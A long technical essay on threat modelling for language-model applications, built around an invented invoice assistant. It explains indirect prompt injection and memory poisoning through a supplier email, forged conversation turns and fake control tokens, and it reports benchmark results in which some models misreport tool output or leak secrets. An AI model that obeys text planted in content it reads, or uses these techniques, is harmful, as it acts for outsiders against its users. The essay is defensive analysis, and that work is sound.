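# Threat modelling for conversation history, retrieved documents and memory in language-model applications

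## Threat modelling and the parts of a language-model application

Threat modelling means examining a system's design for security problems, preferably before anyone has built it. A team draws the system, asks what an attacker could do to each part, and decides how to respond. Microsoft has had documented methods since 1999, as Shostack recounts in *Experiences Threat Modeling at Microsoft* (2008). Much of the vocabulary engineers use today comes from Microsoft, including STRIDE, a checklist of six kinds of threat.

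Threat modelling was developed for conventional software, which handles outside input as data. In an application built on a large language model, the model instead receives a single stretch of text that may contain the developer's instructions, the user's request, search results, earlier conversation and a stranger's email, and it responds to the whole. Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* gives this mixing of instructions and conversation as a main reason to adapt threat modelling, because an attacker's text can work as a command.

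### The procedure

Shostack (2024), in *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling*, reduces threat modelling to four questions. To answer "What are we working on?", the team draws the system, usually as a data flow diagram, though a state machine or a whiteboard sketch will also do. To answer "What can go wrong?", it lists threats by brainstorming or using a checklist. The team then decides what to do about each threat, with the usual options of risk management: mitigate, eliminate, accept or transfer the risk. Microsoft's training in 2008 put redesign first, then a standard defence such as an access-control list, then a custom defence (with caution), and acceptance last.

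Finally, the team asks whether it did a good job. Shostack at first meant this as a fairly mechanical check of whether there was a diagram, whether the team had found threats and filed bugs for them, and whether anyone had fixed the bugs. This is the least developed part of the procedure. Hernan, Lambert and colleagues admit in *Threat Modeling*, their 2006 article on the Microsoft method, that there is no well-established way to measure a threat model's quality. When a reviewer asked for evidence that Microsoft's approaches were the right ones, Shostack claimed only that they were useful.

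An asset is anything of value that the system must protect. Microsoft's *Threat Modeling*, an older guide, makes listing the assets the first step. In ordinary software, assets include databases and credentials. For AI systems, Microsoft adds less tangible assets, including the integrity of prompts, of contextual data, and of the actions taken by agents, which are models that can act through software tools. An attacker capability is something the attacker can do or knows at the outset, such as how to email the company. A useful threat model also states what the attacker cannot do, because a result that assumes direct access to the database may not apply to an attacker who can only send email.

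A team can start a threat model from the assets, the attacker or the software. STRIDE starts from a diagram of the software, partly because the maker of a widely sold program can only guess who will attack it and with what resources.

### Data flow diagrams and trust boundaries

A data flow diagram has four kinds of element:

- An external entity is anything outside the team's control: a person, another company's system, a website.
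- A process is running code.
- A data store holds data at rest, as a file or a database does.
- A data flow is the movement of information between the other elements.

Shostack puts a typical diagram at between 10 and 150 elements.

Microsoft added the trust boundary to these symbols. It is a dotted line marking where data passes between parts that deserve different degrees of trust and so has to be checked. Shostack places the boundary between different privilege levels. Hernan and colleagues place it between trusted and untrusted elements, and call it perhaps the most subjective symbol because trust depends on the purpose. For example, one can trust a dentist to treat one's teeth but not to change one's spark plugs. In most software the two definitions put boundaries in much the same places. They can differ in a language-model application, where a developer's instruction and a stranger's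 email may pass through the same code at the same privilege level, so a team that looks only for changes of privilege will draw no boundary between them.

Hernan and colleagues also offer rules of thumb for a sensible diagram. Every data store needs a writer and a reader, because data does not appear from nowhere or vanish, and a process must always carry data from one place to another. For an application with memory, the team must therefore draw the code that writes memories and ask who reads them later. A sketch with only a user, a model and an answer would leave both out.

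Flows that stay inside a trust boundary are harder to assess. In the article's example, a sales-reporting system, the analysis process writes to its own database. A strict theorist would ignore that flow because the team trusts both ends, while a practitioner would reply that anything can fail. Hernan and colleagues sympathise with both views and base the effort on exposure, so the flow from the internet gets most of the attention. By that reasoning, a memory that the application itself writes and reads would be a low priority.

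### STRIDE

STRIDE is an acronym for six threats, each of which violates a property that a secure system should have. The definitions and examples here follow Shostack's *STRIDE chart* (2007).

| Category | Property it violates | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Authentication | Impersonating someone or something | Pretending to be microsoft.com |
| Tampering | Integrity | Modifying data or code | Changing a program file on disk |
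| Repudiation | Non-repudiation | Denying an action one performed | "I didn't send that email" |
| Information disclosure | Confidentiality | Exposing information to someone with no right to see it | Publishing a customer list |
| Denial of service | Availability | Stopping or degrading a service | Crashing a website |
| Elevation of privilege | Authorisation | Gaining capabilities without permission | A remote stranger runs commands on the machine |

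In Microsoft's early sessions, participants went through the diagram and asked about each category more or less ad hoc. The later technique, STRIDE-per-element, is based on the observation that some categories apply only to some kinds of element.

| Element | Spoofing | Tampering | Repudiation | Information disclosure | Denial of service | Elevation of privilege |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| External entity | Yes | | Yes | | | |
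| Process | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Data store | | Yes | If it holds logs | Yes | Yes | |
| Data flow | | Yes | | Yes | Yes | |

Microsoft's *Threat Modeling Again, What does STRIDE have to do with threat modeling?* explains why some STRIDE threats do not apply to some parts of a system. Elevation of privilege does not apply to a data store, because a store holds data and does not operate at any privilege level. An attacker can impersonate a person, and a person can deny having done something, but tampering with a person is not a software threat. Logs differ from other data stores because an attacker may flood a log with entries to deny an action later.

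The analyst considers every category marked in the table for each element, which produces long lists. Microsoft's *Threat Modeling Again, STRIDE per Element* counts at least 18 threats for a very small diagram and adds that many or most of them will not be meaningful. For example, if any program may call a component, it hardly matters that one caller can pose as another. The analyst's main work is to judge which threats matter, which the table does not show.

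*Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems* (Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) diagrams a real business system that processes customers' emails and writes market reports, partly with language models. The system has 10 processes, 7 data stores, 27 data flows and 2 external entities. Leaving logs aside, the table yields 166 combinations of element and threat for this one system.

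According to Shostack, the table derives from an unpublished analysis of publicly catalogued vulnerabilities and of reports to Microsoft's security response team. Shostack does not claim that it applies universally, and expects other organisations to extend or replace it. An empty cell therefore means that Microsoft tended not to see that threat in its own products. It does not prove that the threat cannot arise, least of all for a store whose contents a language model will later read as guidance.

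Hernan and colleagues acknowledge a further limit. Nobody can yet show that components that are each immune to a threat stay immune in a system, and threats often appear only when the components are combined.

### What the application consists of

A diagram of an AI system has to show more than the model. Microsoft's *Complete AI threat modeling* lists prompt construction, memory access, tool calls, the intake of external data and the points where a human approves an action.

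The model by itself keeps nothing from one call to the next. Apart from its training, it can use only the context window, which is all the text it receives for one response, whatever the source. Each model has a fixed limit on the length of this text, measured in tokens (words or pieces of words). The prompt builder is the code that gathers the text and places it in the window.

The system prompt comes first and holds the developer's standing instructions on what the application is for, which tools it has and what it must not do. After it come the messages, each with a role that marks its source. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company intends its models to behave, defines five roles. System messages come from OpenAI, developer messages from whoever built the application, user messages from the end user, assistant messages from the model, and tool messages from programs.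 In these terms, the system prompt of an outside developer's application is a developer message. The application, not the model, assigns each message's role. If instructions conflict, system messages override developer messages, and developer messages override user messages. Tool output and quoted text have no authority by default. OpenAI says that its production models do not yet fully match the document. The company has since revised the text, but the August 2026 changes listed in its *Model Release Notes* (2026) concern other matters.

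Tools are programs that the model can call to search, or to read or send email. The model produces a message addressed to a tool, and the application runs the tool and appends the result to the conversation as a new message. The application then calls the model again, and the cycle repeats until the model gives a final answer. Some tool calls, such as sending an email, are hard or impossible to undo.

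A session is one continuous conversation or task, and the application discards the context window when it ends. During a session, the application resends the earlier messages, which make up the conversation history, at every turn. When the history outgrows the window, the application has to shorten it. ChatGPT drops part of the history but tends to keep the newest and most relevant material, and the user may not know which parts the model can still see. Another method is compaction, in which a model writes a summary to replace the history.

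Two further sources bring in text from outside the conversation. Retrieval searches a document collection for passages relevant to the request and inserts them into the window as retrieved context. Long-term memory is text that the application stores in one session and brings into later ones. Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026) distinguish three types in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*. Factual memory holds information such as user preferences and company policies. Experience memory records past actions and their outcomes. Procedural memory holds reusable instructions for carrying out a task. Dash, Ge and colleagues consider procedural memory the most damaging place for an attacker to reach because it directly governs execution.

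Formally, Dash and colleagues describe a memory system as three things: a store, a write function that turns context into an update of the store, and a retrieval function that takes a query and returns some of the stored entries. Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryDojo*, a benchmark for attacks on such systems, set the same parts in time. Let M(t) be the state of memory after session t. Before the session starts, the application retrieves

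c(t) = ρ(M(t − 1), x(t)),

where x(t) is the user's request and ρ the search. It places c(t) in the context window along with the request. After the session it computes

M(t) = U(M(t − 1), τ(t)),

where τ(t) is the record of the whole session and U stands for whatever extracting, merging or rewriting the memory system does. The record includes the results of tool calls. An email that the model read in session t is therefore an input to U, and so can affect what the application retrieves in session t + 1 and after.

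### The invoice assistant

The invoice assistant is an invented system that combines these parts. It reads mail, searches documents and remembers preferences for a company's accounts department, and it can send mail.

Two external entities interact with the application: an accounts clerk, who types requests and reads the answers, and the group of outside senders, mostly suppliers, whose emails arrive in the clerk's mailbox. The application has four processes. The prompt builder assembles the context window, and the model produces either an answer or a request for a tool. The tool runner carries out these requests by fetching or sending mail. The memory writer reviews the session when it ends and stores whatever looks worth keeping.

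The assistant has three data stores, and the prompt builder reads from all of them. The transcript holds the conversation history, including the text of every email the tool runner fetched. The document index holds contracts, price lists and old invoices, including some that suppliers wrote. Long-term memory holds short notes such as "the clerk wants totals in euros".

Suppose the clerk asks what a supplier wants. The prompt builder sends the model the system prompt, the clerk's question, some passages from the index and a few notes from memory. The model outputs a tool call for the latest email, and the tool runner fetches the email and adds its text to the transcript. The prompt builder then sends everything to the model again, with the email, and the model generates an answer.

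This section traces one threat through the system, an email from a supplier or from someone who controls a supplier's mailbox. Among ordinary business, the email falsely states that the clerk likes outgoing invoices forwarded to a certain outside address. The scenario adapts one from Yang and colleagues, who point out that an agent without memory may leak one invoice if it follows the email, while an agent with memory may store the sentence as a user preference and apply it to every later invoice, long after the email has left the context window. The assets at stake are the invoices, the assistant's power to send mail in the company's name, and the integrity of the notes it relies on.

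### Injection and poisoning

In a direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user, who types text meant to override the developer's instructions or make the model reveal them. The clerk could try this on the invoice assistant, but the supplier could not, because the supplier has no way to type into it.

Indirect prompt injection removes that obstacle because the attacker plants instructions in content that the model will read later, such as a web page or an email. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the concept and demonstrated it on mock applications built with GPT-4 and on Microsoft's Bing Chat. In most of its cases, the model kept following the planted instructions for the rest of the conversation. That fits how history works, since the application resends the text in the transcript with every turn.

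The same paper describes an early case of an injection that outlived its session. The researchers gave their GPT-4 chat application a simple store for notes. In one session, the application read an injection that made it save part of the attack there. After a reset, it behaved normally until the user asked it to read the last conversation from memory. It then read the saved text and came under the attacker's control again, which in this harmless demonstration meant talking like a pirate. The test used prepared content and a user request that pointed directly to the memory, so it showed that the attack was possible but did not measure how often it would succeed.

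Memory poisoning is the general form of that attack. The attacker gets false or harmful content stored in long-term memory, so that it affects later sessions. Dash and colleagues distinguish it from prompt injection by what the attacker has to achieve. An injection works only while its text is in the context window, so the attacker must get it there again for each new session, whereas poisoning needs only one successful write. The poisoned content must also be in the context window to take effect, but the application's own retrieval puts it there without further action by the attacker.

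A single write to memory does not guarantee harm, however. Dash and colleagues set out three things the attacker must bring about: the agent must write to memory during its normal work, the entry must contain the attacker's chosen content or a paraphrase with the same meaning, and the agent must retrieve the entry in a future session and be influenced by it. The supplier's email could fail at any of these points. The memory writer might store nothing, store only that the supplier raised the subject of forwarding, or store the false preference in a form that no later search retrieves.

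The email can also be used for both attacks. If the model forwards an invoice in the session in which it reads the email, that is an indirect prompt injection. If the model doesn't forward an invoice but the memory writer saves the sentence, the injection has failed, though the poisoning may still succeed. A plausible false statement stored in memory can have the same effect as an instruction, and Dash and colleagues found that defences designed to spot explicit malicious commands miss this kind of content.

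Their attacker has the same modest capabilities as the supplier. Both can place text in material the agent will process and can read public documentation. Neither can read or edit the memory, change the system prompt, write messages as the user or observe the model's reasoning, and neither knows which model is in use. Yang and colleagues also limit the attacker to outside content. In their benchmark, the poisoned text is added once, to the result of a single tool call. Dash and colleagues exclude systems in which several users share one memory store. The invoice assistant stays within that limit because it has one clerk and one memory. A department whose clerks shared the same notes would also have to model the other clerks as possible attackers.

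## Where the trust boundary falls when a prompt is assembled

The invoice assistant runs on a server the company controls, and an engineer used to web applications would draw the trust boundary around that server. The supplier's email crosses that boundary when the tool runner fetches it. After that, it passes only between programs the company wrote until it enters the same context window as the developer's instructions. Tracing one request through the prompt builder shows where a check could still be added.

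### One request, step by step

The prompt builder starts with a list of messages, each with a role and some text. The model only continues a sequence of tokens, so a chat template turns the list into one sequence, with special tokens to mark where each message begins and its role. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, the manual page of a widely used software library, shows two models built on the same base model that need different markers. A model performs much worse with the wrong markers.

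OpenAI (2025) published the full specification of one such format, harmony, for its gpt-oss models. A harmony message consists of a start token, a header that names the role, a separator token, the content and an end token, in that order. Each of these marker tokens has its own number in the model's vocabulary (the start token is 200006). The content becomes ordinary tokens, whoever wrote it.

Suppose the invoice assistant uses such a model, and the clerk asks what a supplier wants. Harmony has the same five roles as the *Model Spec* and none for a retrieved passage or a stored note, so the assistant's developer has to choose where to put them. In this version, the developer puts the notes at the end of the developer message and the passages in the user message, before the clerk's question. After the tool runner fetches the email, the sequence is as follows.

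| Order | Role in the header | Content | Possible authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | System | The model's identity, the date, settings | The developer, following OpenAI's format |
| 2 | Developer | Instructions and the list of tools, then notes from long-term memory | The developer; for the notes, anyone whose text the memory writer has read |
| 3 | User | Passages from the document index, then the question | Colleagues and suppliers; the clerk |
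| 4 | Assistant | Reasoning and a request for the latest email | The model |
| 5 | Tool | The text of the email | The supplier, or whoever controls the mailbox |
| 6 | Assistant | Nothing yet | The prompt builder opens this message for the model to complete |

The model needs two calls to reach this point. The first call contains the system, developer and user messages, plus the opening of an assistant message. Hugging Face explains that without this opening, the model might continue the user's message instead of answering it. The model generates its reasoning, the tool request and then a special token. At that token, the application stops the model and runs the tool. For the second call, the prompt builder appends the email under a header that has the tool's name in place of a role, opens a new assistant message and sends the whole sequence again, including the model's earlier reasoning.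 OpenAI tells developers to keep the reasoning while tool calls are under way and generally to drop it once the model has given a final answer.

The first version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2024) described the user role as also being a "catch-all" for data the developer wants to give the model. Because the application assigns the roles, a role marker records where the prompt builder put a piece of text, which may have little to do with who wrote it. In harmony's order of priority, developer messages come second and tool messages last. The supplier's false sentence about forwarding invoices has the lowest priority if it arrives in an email, but if the memory writer has stored it, the next session's prompt builder puts it in the developer message, where it has the second-highest priority.

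### Past the edge of the server

A web application can safely accept untrusted text because later components can keep it separate from commands. In a parameterised database query, for example, the database engine never interprets the user's input as an instruction. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains that language models have no equivalent protection. They predict the next token from all the text so far, and nothing in that process enforces a boundary between instructions and data.

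A check at the edge of the server can still establish that the email is well formed, carries no malware and comes from the supplier's mailbox. But it doesn't limit how the email's text affects the model once that text is in the same prompt as the developer's instructions. There is also no change of privilege further in where a second trust boundary could be drawn, because the model has the same tools whether the context window contains only the clerk's words or the supplier's as well.

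### The model as a confused deputy

A confused deputy is a program that a less privileged party tricks into using its authority on that party's behalf. Here, the invoice assistant has authority that the supplier lacks, to send mail in the company's name. If the email leads the model to forward an invoice, the mail server receives a valid request from an authorised program, without the supplier having to steal a password or break into anything.

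In conventional software, a developer can make the deputy check whether the party that asked has a right to the action, but only if the deputy can identify that party. The model's tool request contains a recipient and a message, but no record of which passage in the window led to it, and often several passages together did. David C argues that developers can fix ordinary confused deputies, but that language models are "inherently confusable", so developers have to manage the risk and some of it will remain. In David C's judgement, there is "a good chance" that nobody will ever fix prompt injection completely.

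The worst case to plan for is then an attacker with direct access to every tool the model can call. David C also passes on a rule from a discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that a model's privileges should drop to those of any party whose text it processes. If this rule were applied strictly, the invoice assistant could no longer send mail once it had read a supplier's email, so it could not reply to suppliers. A workable version needs finer distinctions and code outside the model to enforce them.

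### Three places to draw the line

The first of three competing diagrams appears in *Threat Modeling LLM Applications*, which GTKlondike published in 2023 on the site of the AI Village, a community concerned with AI security. The diagram places three boundaries around the model. The first separates it from users, websites and emails, the second from server-side functions, and the third from private data such as internal documents. The first boundary works in both directions, because outsiders who influence what the model reads can also influence what it writes. This diagram improves on a single line around the server, since the invoice assistant's request to send mail would now cross a boundary on its way to the tool runner.

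The diagram depends on GTKlondike's assumption that prompts from server-side functions come only from internal channels. GTKlondike counts the parsing of email as external input, but in the invoice assistant, email reaches the model through the tool runner, which is a server-side function. An analyst would therefore have to treat the tool runner's output as external whenever it contains mail, although the diagram puts it on the internal side. Private data raises a similar problem. The threats listed at the private data boundary concern leaks of confidential material, so an old contract in the document index counts as something to protect, even if a supplier wrote it. Long-term memory does not appear in the diagram.

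Nagaraja and Bahsi, in *Cyber Threat Modeling of an LLM-Based Healthcare System*, drew a much more detailed diagram in 2025. Their system answers questions from patients and doctors, and has 5 external entities, 7 processes, 4 data stores and 33 data flows. They divide it into eight zones:

- User: the patient or doctor.
- Healthcare Platform: the platform and its patient database.
- External Resources: a translator, a knowledge base and analysis models.
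- Orchestrator: the Task Executor, the Task Planner and the Data Pipeline, a store for intermediate results.
- LLM Interaction: the language model.
- External Communication: the outside repository that supplies new model versions.
- Model Management: the deployment process and the model store.
- Data Logging: performance monitoring and the logs.

They treat every flow between zones as suspect and generally don't analyse components inside a zone directly. Nagaraja and Bahsi (2026), in *Goal-Driven Risk Assessment for LLM-Powered Systems*, base attack trees on the same zones and explicitly assume that flows inside a zone are secure because the components trust each other.

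The invoice assistant is a good test of this assumption. Its orchestrator zone would contain the prompt builder, the tool runner, the memory writer, the transcript and long-term memory. The analyst would examine the email's arrival at the tool runner, and everything that passes to and from the model. The rule would exempt these flows:

1. from the tool runner to the transcript;
2. from the transcript to the prompt builder;
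3. from the transcript to the memory writer;
4. from the memory writer to long-term memory;
5. from long-term memory to the prompt builder, in a later session.

All but the second lie on the route that carries the supplier's sentence from one session into the next. Every program on that route may work exactly as its developer intended. The prompt builder's developer has good reason to trust the memory writer's code, but should not extend that trust to a stranger's sentence that the memory writer copied. The analyst would look at the note again when it crosses to the model in the later session, but by then the diagram shows it coming from the company's own store. The rule exempts the flows where the application could still have recorded that the sentence came from an email.

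The healthcare system has the same weakness. Its Data Pipeline holds users' prompts and metadata from external sources, and both the Task Executor and the Task Planner read from it. However, Nagaraja and Bahsi do not follow their own rule strictly. They analyse the Data Pipeline as their example of a data store and find that an attacker could exploit poor input validation to insert misleading metadata. They also list indirect prompt injection as a threat to the model. A team that took the rule literally would miss the metadata threat. The simplest fix is to give any store that holds outside text its own zone.

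Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes*, audited the source code of OpenClaw, an agent that people install on their own computers. Every stage of OpenClaw runs with the user's full privileges, so they place boundaries where data reaches a sensitive operation rather than where privileges change. The boundary relevant to prompt assembly is at the prompt builder and the memory writer, where the test is whether text is "safe to place in trusted instructions". This test applies to users' requests, retrieved documents, tool results and stored memories. The other boundaries concern tools, files, the network and access control, and correspond to threat categories from STRIDE.

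The prompt builder is the best of the three places for the check in the invoice assistant, because all text must pass through it to reach the model. The check is hard to do well, though. A note that the clerk likes invoices forwarded to a certain address is safe if the clerk wrote it and dangerous if the supplier did, and the words may be identical. The prompt builder can tell the two apart only if earlier components recorded the note's source. Zhang and colleagues searched for places where a check was missing and excluded failures that depend on the model's judgement of meaning. Their work therefore gives more support for putting the check in the prompt builder than for the claim that it can be done well there.

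### Role markers and instruction priority

Many developers rely on a further boundary inside the context window, which consists of the role markers and the model's training to respect them. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, a study from OpenAI, define the intended behaviour formally. Let B(0) be the set of all possible responses, and let C(i) be the set that the instructions of the i-th role allow, counting from the highest priority down. Then

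B(i) = B(i − 1) ∩ C(i) if this intersection is not empty, and B(i) = B(i − 1) otherwise.

The model should follow a lower-priority instruction only if it is compatible with everything above it. Suppose the developer message tells the assistant to send each invoice only to the customer named on it. An instruction in the email to send copies elsewhere conflicts with that, so the model should ignore it. If no higher-priority message mentions copies, there is no conflict, and under this rule alone the model should follow the supplier's instruction. OpenAI's current policy addresses this by giving tool output no authority by default. The policy is less effective against a false statement of the clerk's preferences, which is not phrased as an instruction and, once stored, no longer arrives as tool output.

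Training makes this behaviour more likely but does not guarantee it. Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini on conflicts between roles, using a second model that kept revising its attacks against the latest version. Average robustness rose from 84.1% to 94.1% across 16 benchmarks, and from 63.8% to 88.2% against human testers who adapted their attacks. The side effects were small. In ordinary chat, the model's win rate against OpenAI's older o1 fell from 71% to 66%. The more recent *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) trains models to treat low-priority instructions as data for the high-priority ones to operate on, as a function operates on its arguments.

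For the supplier's email, the relevant conflict is between the user and a tool result. *IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) tested 32 model configurations on 2,323 conflicts, five times each. On average, models followed the system prompt over a conflicting user 84.6% of the time, but followed the user's task over text planted in tool output only 69.6% of the time. Models differed widely in the tool-output test, where Claude Opus 4.6 scored 100% and Qwen 3 235B scored 5.4%.

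The type of request also mattered. Models resisted 80.3% of planted attempts to make them disclose information and 77.7% of those to make them take unauthorised tool actions, but only 45.4% of those to make them misreport what a tool had returned. On these figures, the invoice assistant would be more likely to give the clerk a false account of an email than to send an invoice to a stranger. The false account would then be part of the transcript, under the assistant's own role.

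Warnings in the system prompt helped some models. Average resistance to planted text was 63.4% without a warning, 69.3% with a short one and 76.2% with a detailed one. Resistance rose from 31.0% to 88.9% for Grok 4.20 but stayed at about 5% for Qwen 3 235B. A developer who adds a warning therefore needs to test it on the model in use.

A model that resists every attack in a fixed set may still fail against an attacker who keeps trying. In *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets*, Zoppi Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini (2026) put a random code in the system prompts of 363 models and told each model never to reveal it. An AI agent steered by a human researcher then tried to talk the models into revealing the code, and 296 did so at least once. The attacker here was the user, who could see each reply and try again, which made the attack easier than it would be for the supplier. The study counts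 any single success, so it does not measure how often a model would fail.

Repetition alone raises an attacker's chance of success, however. If a defence fails with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, at least one of n attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. At the 5.9% average failure rate left after the GPT-5-Mini training, the probability that at least one of twenty emails gets through is about 70%. Real attempts are not independent and benchmark attacks differ from supplier emails, so the figure only illustrates why a failure rate that looks low for one message may be too high for a mailbox that receives many.

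Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, offer an explanation for these failures. They wrapped identical passages of web text in different role markers and trained a simple classifier to recognise the role from the model's internal activations. Because the passages were the same, the classifier could learn only the effect of the markers. They then tested it on text written like a user's message but wrapped in tool-output markers. In four models, the style outweighed the markers, and the classifier assigned the text a 76–88% probability of being user text and never more than a 20% probability of being tool output.

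This measure also predicted whether attacks worked. Ye and colleagues planted in web pages the same command to leak a file, framed in 212 ways, and ran 1,000 attempts. The attack succeeded in 2% of attempts where the command registered least as user text and 70% where it registered most. In a separate test, most models followed an ordinary planted command in 0–2% of cases, but in 56–70% when it came with text that imitated the model's own reasoning. The probes cover only four models of moderate size, so larger ones may keep roles apart better. Still, Ye and colleagues cite 2025 work by Nasr and colleagues in which human testers reached 100% success against models with near-perfect benchmark scores.

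A threat model should therefore treat role markers as a mitigation that sometimes fails, and the team should record the failure rate along with the language model and kind of attack it was measured for. The analysis should still include the email's path to the model.

### Whether the boundaries are dynamic

In *Applying MAESTRO to Real-World Agentic AI Threat Models*, a Cloud Security Alliance article, Leath and Huang (2026) claim that trust boundaries in agents are "dynamic and defined by the LLM's behavior at runtime". They point out that a single message may lead the model to read a file, run a command, query a database and send the results elsewhere. Each action crosses a different boundary, and an attacker's text can influence which actions the model takes.

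The observation is correct about which boundaries the data crosses on a given occasion, but the places where it can cross are mostly fixed in code. In the invoice assistant, the code puts notes in the developer message, passages in the user message and emails in tool messages. It also determines which tools exist and when the memory writer runs. A team can list all of this before the clerk types anything. Leath and Huang's own scanner, TITO, takes this approach, using only source code. It read a sample agent's code in about three seconds, mapped 169 data flows and reported four boundary crossings that lacked validation.

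What does change at run time is the set of sources in the window. Before the tool runner fetches the email, the window may hold nothing from the supplier, if no note or passage happens to come from there. Afterwards, anything the model generates may reflect the supplier's wishes, for as long as the email remains in the history. A cautious team would rate the whole window by its least trusted source:

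trust(window) = min { trust(s) : s is a source present in the window }.

The diagram should show every point where the prompt builder can insert text, along with the least trusted author who could reach it, even if most sessions never involve that author. Agents like OpenClaw are harder to diagram because they can load third-party skills, which may add new tools and sources of text after the team has finished the diagram. The skill loader is still part of the code, so the team can draw it as an entry point and give it the trust level of the least trusted skill it will accept.

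## Conversation history and sessions as untrusted input

The prompt builder resends the conversation history at every turn, and the model has no other record of its earlier output. If someone edits an assistant message in that history, the model will usually treat the edited version as its own.

### Who holds the history

Some applications store the conversation history in the user's browser, which sends all of it to the server with each new message. This reduces the storage the developer needs, but it lets the user rewrite any turn. The invoice assistant keeps its transcript on the company's server and accepts only the new message from the clerk.

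The model provider can also hold the history. OpenAI lets developers resend the earlier messages or give the ID of a stored response or conversation. Stored responses last 30 days by default, while conversations have no such limit and can continue across sessions and devices. According to Anthropic's guide *Using the Messages API*, developers who build on its Claude models normally send the full history with every request. A test feature lets Anthropic keep the thread instead, until five minutes after the last request.

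| Where the history is | Who can alter earlier turns |
|---|---|
| The user's browser or app | The user, or malicious software on the user's device |
| The application's server | The developer's staff and code, or an intruder who can write to the transcript |
| The provider's server | The provider, or any program that holds the application's access key |

The last row depends on what the provider allows. OpenAI lists operations for adding and deleting items in a stored conversation, so a fault in the application can still corrupt the history even though OpenAI stores it. The stored history may also lack something the developer expects. OpenAI's technical reference page *Compact a response* warns that a request which refers to a previous response by ID does not inherit that response's instructions. A developer who overlooks this will run later turns without the rules set in the first turn.

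Several recent Claude models accept system messages in the middle of a conversation, and Anthropic gives these the same authority as the system prompt. If an application forwards a conversation history held by the browser without checking each message's role, the user can therefore add instructions that carry the developer's authority.

The supplier is not in the table because the supplier cannot edit earlier turns in any of these arrangements. But every arrangement still includes the text of the supplier's email in the history.

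### Forged turns

In a forged history, the caller inserts assistant turns that the model never wrote. Model providers can't simply reject these turns, because developers have legitimate uses for them, such as showing the model examples of good answers. Anthropic expressly permits "synthetic assistant messages". *Dialogue Injection Attack* (2025) points out that anyone who can call a model through a chat API can set the earlier assistant responses directly.

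In the Microsoft study *Jailbreaking is (Mostly) Simpler Than You Think*, Russinovich and Salem (2025) describe the Context Compliance Attack. The attacker fabricates a short conversation history in which the assistant has already discussed a forbidden subject and offered further details, then accepts the offer. They tested the attack on 18 models with 11 kinds of prohibited content, from a phone scam to instructions for a bomb. They made five attempts at each task, checked the outputs by hand and counted a success if any attempt worked. Sixteen models produced prohibited content for at least one task, usually at the first attempt, and only the two Llama 2 models resisted on every task.

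These results show that the attack is easy, but they don't isolate the effect of the forged turns. Russinovich and Salem don't report how often the same requests succeed without them, and some of the tasks, such as a foul-mouthed rant about inflation, are mild enough that a model might have complied anyway.

*Hidden in Plain Sight* (Wei, Zhao and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study, did make such a comparison. The researchers asked models whether they agreed with stereotypes about various groups. When the history contained two forged answers agreeing with similar statements, average agreement by Vicuna, an open model, rose from 7% to 69%.

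Wei and colleagues also studied people who use a chatbot through its website and can't edit the history. Such a user can write a fake exchange inside a single message, formatted so that the model treats it as earlier turns. The format doesn't have to match the model's own. A search program, guided by another language model, tried different role names and separators, then asked the target to repeat its last reply. With the best formats, GPT-3.5 repeated the forged reply instead of the real one in 98% of tests, and Llama 3 8B did so in 92%. OpenAI's filter blocked many messages that contained its actual markers, but the search found formats that didn't use them.

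The effect on refusals varied more. A crude command to ignore instructions got past Vicuna's refusals in 2% of cases on its own and in 66% when combined with a forged acceptance, but the combination almost always failed against Llama 3. Wei and colleagues counted any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a success, which may overstate how often the attacker got something useful.

The supplier could try the same trick by email. *Same Bytes, Different Authority* (2026) tests forged turns placed in tool output, which is where the invoice assistant's emails arrive. One forged block ended the tool's message, added a system message with the attacker's instruction and began an assistant reply that accepted it. In tests on two open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1, the attack succeeded in 91.4% of cases on one and 99.0% on the other when the software encoded the forged markers as the model's real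 control tokens. When the markers were split into ordinary tokens, success fell to 70.5% and 37.5%. Renaming the forged system turn as a user turn barely changed the drop, so the false boundary between turns mattered more than the role given to the forged turn. The invoice assistant's developer should prevent email text from becoming control tokens, but on these figures that is only a partial defence.

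### Whether models notice

A model might recognise that it did not write a turn. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, using trivial choices on which each model had a stable preference, such as between indie games and blockbusters. In one condition, they inserted an earlier assistant turn that argued for the option the model didn't prefer, then asked for a final answer. Afterwards they asked the model whether anyone had inserted any of its messages.

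Claude Opus 4.5 identified only about 9% of these forged turns, although it never raised a false alarm. In another 28% of cases, it returned to its usual preference without identifying the turn as forged. In the rest, it accepted the false statement and stayed consistent with it. It detected tampering more often, in 35% of cases, when the researchers altered its reasoning.

Those figures come from asking the models directly, which an application would not normally do. Wang and colleagues also gave 14 models ordinary conversations in which one assistant turn had been replaced, and asked them to continue. The models almost never objected unprompted, and only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 ever did. Models warned in advance detected more replaced turns but also raised false alarms. In records of programming work, Claude Opus 4.6 denied writing most of its own successful turns as well as other models'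 turns. Newer models may do better, but a developer cannot rely on a model to detect tampering with the history.

### What a signature proves

Russinovich and Salem propose two remedies but tested neither. The server can keep the history itself, which requires storing every conversation, or it can sign the history and let the client store it.

To sign a history, the server computes a tag for each turn from a secret key. A simple scheme is

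t(i) = MAC(k; s, i, r(i), m(i), t(i − 1)),

where k is the key, s identifies the customer and session, i is the turn's position, r(i) its role and m(i) its text. MAC stands for message authentication code, a function whose output nobody can feasibly produce without the key. (A digital signature does the same job with separate keys for signing and checking.) When the browser returns the history, the server recomputes the tags. If the user has changed a word, swapped two turns, relabelled a user message as an assistant message or pasted in a turn from another session, the tags no longer match.

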